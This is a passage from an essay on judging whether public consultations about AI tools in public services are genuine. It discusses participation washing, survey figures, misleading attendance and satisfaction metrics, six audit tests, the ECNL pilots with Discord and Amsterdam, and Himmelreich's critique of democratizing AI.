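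The same thing could easily happen in a consultation about a benefits tool. A claimant explains that her employer reports wages late, the developers change the tool to account for this, and she watches it get her example right. She now has good reason to trust it on late wages, but not on cases involving lodgers or shared custody, which nobody tested. An agency can reduce the risk of misplaced trust by running the revised tool on cases that participants have not seen and showing them all the failures, including those that affect other groups. Some participants will probably, and rightly, trust the tool less after seeing these failures.

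### Does seeking a licence turn consultation into persuasion?

Critics can reasonably object that an organisation seeking a social licence already knows what answer it wants, so it will choose friendly participants, describe the benefits first and count a rise in approval as success. This suspicion is almost as old as the phrase "social licence". Vanclay quotes an investment magazine columnist who noted in November 1996 that the water company United Utilities had adopted the principle of maintaining "a strong social licence to operate", and that it also had an unusually long list of public relations advisers.

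In Kallina and colleagues' survey, few AI practitioners said they consult people to increase trust. Those who do can end up persuading people without meaning to, because they start to judge every safeguard by whether it makes people say yes. Wildemann and Ambach tested two safeguards by that standard. They had 205 Swiss residents try a chatbot about upcoming votes, then asked them to donate their anonymised conversations to train a public AI model. Each participant got a label explaining how the data would be used, a dashboard for limiting its use, both, or neither.

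Neither safeguard affected donations, but 91.7% of participants donated, which left little room for improvement. People who agree to test a civic chatbot are also likely to be more willing to donate than most. The dashboard did make participants feel more in control, and they used it to restrict what the researchers could do with their data. A team interested only in donations would have dropped the dashboard as useless, even though it gave people a say that they clearly wanted.

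The best reply to the objection is that public services need acceptance more than companies do, because the people who use them cannot go elsewhere. Someone who dislikes her bank's fraud checks can move her account, but a claimant who fears that applying will lead to an investigation may not apply. A patient who thinks that strangers will read her records may not tell her doctor what is wrong, a danger that critics of care.data raised. Such distrust harms the person as well as the service, so an agency cannot build a good system and ignore what people think of it.

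This is a good reason to care about acceptance, but it also makes acceptance harder to recognise. People who have no alternative will fill in the form whether they approve or not, so the fact that no applicant opted out of Amsterdam's welfare model is weak evidence that they approved of it. An agency has to ask through someone who has no power over claimants' payments, and be prepared for claimants to say no.

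An agency that consults people about an AI tool should want their trust to vary with the tool's performance. If a benefits tool works well for people with steady wages and badly for people with irregular ones, the second group should trust it less after an honest consultation. If both groups trust it equally, the agency has probably persuaded people with irregular wages to rely on a tool that is likely to delay their payments.

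## How to judge whether a consultation was real

Someone checking a consultation usually starts after the meetings have ended and has little evidence beyond the organisation's own report. A regulator can demand more, a journalist can file a freedom of information request, and a community group can talk to the people who took part. All of them need to know what to look for, because weak and strong consultations can produce very similar reports.

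### Participation washing

Kim and colleagues credit Mona Sloane and others with the criticism of *participation washing*, the pretence of giving people a say. Sloane and the others objected to methods that benefit designers at participants' expense and manufacture consent for undemocratic decisions. Maas and Moreno Inglés similarly warn in *Beyond Participatory AI* (2024) that talk of empowerment can hide private gain.

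Washing requires a misleading claim as well as a lack of influence. Suppose an agency tells claimants that it has already bought a tool and only wants help with the wording of a letter. That is weak participation, but it misleads nobody. It becomes washing if the agency later states in its annual report that claimants "helped shape the tool". The official who wrote that sentence may believe it, so a checker should compare the claim with what people could influence rather than guess at motives.

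Vague language makes it harder to judge whether a consultation was real. In *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, Lin uses the term *democracy washing* to describe using the label "democratizing AI" so loosely that it blocks scrutiny. A company that makes its software cheaper and a city that gives residents a vote on surveillance could both use the label.

### How common weak participation is

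Some of the most detailed figures come from the 80 papers that Delgado and colleagues reviewed in 2023.

| What the project did | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Let people influence the user interface | 80 |
| Had its leaders choose the participants | 74 |
| Met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Involved people in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Let people comment on the model, its objective or its thresholds | 8 |
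| Found participants through relationships with community groups | 6 |
| Involved community members from beginning to end | 3 |
| Let people rule out AI | 0 |

The zero is weaker evidence than the other figures. Delgado and colleagues point out that these were AI projects by definition, and if participants had talked a team out of using AI, the team might never have written a paper about an AI system. The other figures are stronger evidence because researchers who publish a paper on participation probably take it more seriously than most developers do. One of the 12 researchers interviewed admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. That may be true, but readers of the paper need to know how long the participation lasted.

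In Mushkani's 2026 atlas, 85 of 131 projects (65%) involved people in defining the problem, whereas only 10% of Delgado and colleagues' projects involved them in order to shape the purpose. This difference isn't evidence of three years of progress, because the atlas includes only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions. Mushkani left out projects that only tested a product on users and those whose participation claims were purely aspirational, so the atlas can't show how common weak participation is.

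Even in this favourable selection, people rarely influenced the model itself. Projects involved people in governance in 72 cases and evaluation in 57, but in training the model in only 16 and developing it in nine. A project could count at more than one stage. The most common types were community-led projects (39), co-design (26) and participatory governance (22), while only six projects were public consultations.

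Influence by "frontline practitioners" also counts under the inclusion rule, so a welfare project could qualify because caseworkers had a say, even if no claimant did. A documented way to influence decisions does not prove that anyone succeeded in using it.

Public documents have other gaps. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and four countries (the United States, Britain, Canada and Kenya) account for 71 of the projects. Informal projects and those kept quiet for participants' safety are easy to miss. Mushkani gave 25 projects the lowest of three grades for evidence and marked 24 for further review. Only 29 projects have a known end year. Many of the others are still running, but readers can't tell when participation stopped in the rest.

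Neither collection is a random sample of what companies and governments do, so neither gives the share of consultations that are washing. The atlas is more useful for its minimum standard of documentation. Mushkani expects a record to show at which stage people took part, who they were, which decisions they influenced and how their input reached those decisions. If a consultation report lacks any of these, the checker should ask for the missing information before going further.

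### Numbers that mislead

Organisations like to report meetings held, attendance and satisfaction because these are easy to count. Suppose an agency announces 12 meetings with a total attendance of 300. The sign-in sheets show that eight of its own staff and ten charity workers came to every meeting, which accounts for 216 of the 300. The other 84 came from 21 claimants who each attended four times, so the agency's total is accurate but includes only 21 affected people.

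Satisfaction scores leave out people who dropped out. If 24 people start a consultation, 12 leave after the first session and 10 of the remaining 12 say they are satisfied, the agency can report 83% satisfaction. Only 42% of those who started said they were satisfied, and the people who left probably had the most to criticise.

People can also be pleased with a process that changes nothing. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) describes a 2019 experiment by Lee and others in which groups could discuss and alter an algorithm's division of goods. This made people see the algorithm as fairer, although 80% of the groups kept its division. They may have valued the discussion or found that no other division was better. An auditor who saw only the fairness ratings could not tell whether the groups had changed anything.

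Leaving out neutral answers can make support look stronger. In a workshop described in *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), residents compared an AI image generator tuned to local preferences about public space with the original version. Of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the tuned version, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. A city could truthfully announce that 70% of the judgements that expressed a preference favoured the tuned version, though only a third of all judgements did. Mushkani publishes the neutral answers and argues that cities should treat them as information about contested values.

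### Six tests and the documents to ask for

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and its partner SocietyInside drew on over 300 individuals and groups to work out what makes engagement meaningful. Their *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025) identifies three elements: a purpose shared by participants and organisers, a trustworthy process, and a visible impact on the organisation.

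The framework is mainly for organisers, though ECNL and SocietyInside also intend it to help campaign groups decide whether to take part and judge the result afterwards. It is less useful to campaign groups because organisers mostly assess themselves. One checklist question is whether "we" are open and honest about the project's purpose, and few organisers will answer no. The tests below cover much of the same ground but require documents.

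| Test | What to ask for | Answer that should worry you |
|---|---|---|
| Were affected people there themselves? | The number of participants in each role, and how the organisation recruited them | "We engaged the community", but the list contains only charities, experts and staff |
| Could the organisation still have stopped? | The invitation, the options paper and the contract, all with dates | It signed the contract before the first session and told participants that everything was open |
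| What changed because of them? | The plan from before the consultation and a log of later changes | "Feedback informed our work throughout" |
| Did it answer objections? | The demands it rejected, its reasons and who decided | "There weren't any" |
| Did participants confirm the account? | The draft they received and their corrections | They first saw the report when everyone else did |
| Did anything continue after launch? | The budget, the name of the person responsible and the problems people have reported since | The project team has disbanded and nobody has taken over |

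A list of participants may include people who are not themselves affected. The ECNL and SocietyInside framework accepts charities, academics, relatives and carers as proxies for affected people, which is reasonable if the organisation labels them as proxies. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a public ledger of contributions that would require such labels. The framework's inclusion checklist also suggests generating synthetic data points for underrepresented groups. These may help to balance a dataset, but an auditor should not count them as participants. The framework's sample stakeholder map gives older people as an example of a group with low impact and low influence, which would be badly wrong for a tool that assesses pensions or social care. An auditor should ask for participants' numbers and roles but not their names, since claimants may have taken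 part on condition that the agency never learned who they were.

Dates are the best evidence of whether the organisation could still have stopped the system. Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that, to avoid participation washing, organisations must let people refuse a system altogether. That is the right standard for an organisation that claims to have consulted people on whether to use AI. But a consultation on a narrower question can also be real if the organisation explained the limits beforehand, as ECNL and SocietyInside advise, so that people could decide whether to take part.

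To tell whether a consultation led to a change, the checker needs the earlier plan, because organisations sometimes credit participants with changes they had already planned. It also helps to see the change itself, such as a new letter or an altered threshold. A consultation may still have been real if nothing changed, because participants may have liked the plan or the organisation may have had good reasons for refusing their requests. If it refused them, its answers to objections matter more.

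An empty list of objections is suspicious because any varied group will want some things that conflict. Some demands may also be missing because they did not fit the official headings, as Pandey and Saxena warn. To find such gaps, the checker can ask a participant or a campaign group what they demanded, then look for it in the organisation's list. If it is missing, the checker can ask about that specific omission.

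Participants are also the best people to confirm the organisation's account of the consultation. ECNL and SocietyInside recommend that participants evaluate the process, anonymously if they wish, and that organisers record how people respond to the final decisions. Anyone who contacts participants through a community group to check the account should include those who left early.

Asking who on the technical team receives complaints can help show what happened after launch. Lindsey Andersen of Business for Social Responsibility, quoted in the framework, says the staff who lead an engagement are sometimes not part of the product team and lose touch with the product once the engagement ends. They may be unable to tell participants what became of their suggestions, even if they want to.

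The six answers should not be added up into a score, because an organisation could do well on five and still have signed the contract before it spoke to anyone. If paperwork is missing, participants' own accounts deserve more weight. Missing paperwork doesn't prove bad faith, since a small council may have listened carefully but kept poor notes.

### The tests applied to two pilots

ECNL tried out its framework in 2023 and 2024 with Discord and the city of Amsterdam. Discord is a social media platform whose safety team builds models that flag and moderate abuse, with a focus on teenagers. Amsterdam was developing "scan bikes" that use image recognition in public spaces. The table is based on short descriptions of these pilots by ECNL and SocietyInside. These are not independent impact assessments, as both organisations have an interest in the framework's success.

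| Test | Discord's safety models | Amsterdam's scan bikes |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people present | Unclear: ECNL gathered outside voices but does not say whether teenagers took part | Yes, residents took part, though ECNL does not say which residents |
| Stopping possible | Unclear: talks began at the ideas stage, which left room for it | Unclear: residents valued knowing how much influence they had, but ECNL does not say whether they could reject the bikes |
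| Traceable change | None named; Discord promised to use the feedback and report changes | Yes: a citizen panel asked for lights and recognisable stickers, and the city added them |
| Objections answered | No example | Developers responded quickly to feedback, but there is no example of a refusal |
| Account confirmed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Continued after launch | ECNL will watch what Discord does and advise if asked | Not mentioned |

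The lights and stickers are a change that anyone can check, and they make it easier to notice that a bike is scanning the street. They do not affect what the bikes record or whether the city should use them. A resident who opposed the bikes would learn little from this account about how the city treated that view.

An organisation may still have done well where the table has "unclear" or "not mentioned". ECNL helped Amsterdam write an engagement plan with goals, stakeholders, methods and a budget, so an auditor would ask to see that plan next. The auditor would ask Discord for the product changes it promised to report. ECNL states that the Discord pilot was not meant as an audit, so Discord should not present it as one.

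### The case against relying on participation

Some critics think even well-run participation is the wrong way to control AI. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that broad participation uses resources in ways that create injustice, duplicates existing governance, and leads to moral oversights of its own. He also thinks it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it.

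If a careful consultation with 24 people costs about £20,000, an agency with 50 AI systems would spend about £1 million to hold one for each. The agency already answers to a minister, a parliament, auditors and the courts. Himmelreich would rather improve the democratic quality of the administration itself, which for a benefits agency might mean clearer reasons for decisions and stronger oversight by elected representatives.

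Himmelreich also denies that AI creates a special need for public approval. According to Maas and Moreno Inglés, he argues that the heavy burden of participation might be justified where something coerces people, has pervasive effects or draws them into a shared system of cooperation. He thinks AI does not meet these conditions. In his view, it coerces people only in areas that are already coercive, such as government and the courts, and its pervasive effects come from the society around it.

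Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that participation is expensive and that not everyone should be involved in everything, but they think representative groups should be. They argue that people today can't opt out of AI, because medicine, finance and the courts depend on it, and that this is a form of coercion. That stretches the word "coercion" a long way, since people can't opt out of electricity either. Their stronger argument is that a system's effects can't be separated from its design, because choices such as how to define "fair" determine which groups suffer from its errors. Amsterdam had to make that choice for its welfare model.

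The argument about coercion hardly matters for a benefits tool, because Himmelreich already accepts that government is coercive. The disagreement is over whether existing institutions are enough. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* argues that people who rely on outside democratic control underestimate how far AI already influences democratic processes. Elected representatives also can't oversee a system they haven't heard of, and Amsterdam's councillors heard of the welfare pilot very late.

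Wielinga and Buijsman defend participation even where it does not improve the result. They argue that by listening to the people a system affects, its developers treat them as equals and avoid dominating them, and that a fair process can matter more than the best outcome. They add that a hearing counts only if decision-makers are willing to consider what people need. Without that condition, an organisation could use their argument to justify a consultation meant only to make people feel heard.

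Other philosophers think Himmelreich's criticism is too narrow. Lin points out that it addresses direct, broad participation in governing AI, not other approaches such as involving people in a system's design. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but accept that democratising AI may have real drawbacks.

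Himmelreich's argument works well against consulting everyone about everything, and against substituting consultation for courts and inspectors. It is less persuasive against asking a few affected people about a tool that could stop their income, because better administrators would still need to know what goes wrong. An agency could test the cost argument by spending £20,000 on consulting claimants about one tool and £20,000 on an expert review of the tool's past decisions, then comparing the problems each found. The experts might well find more wrong payments, but they would be unlikely to find people who were too afraid of the tool to apply, because those people have no case file.
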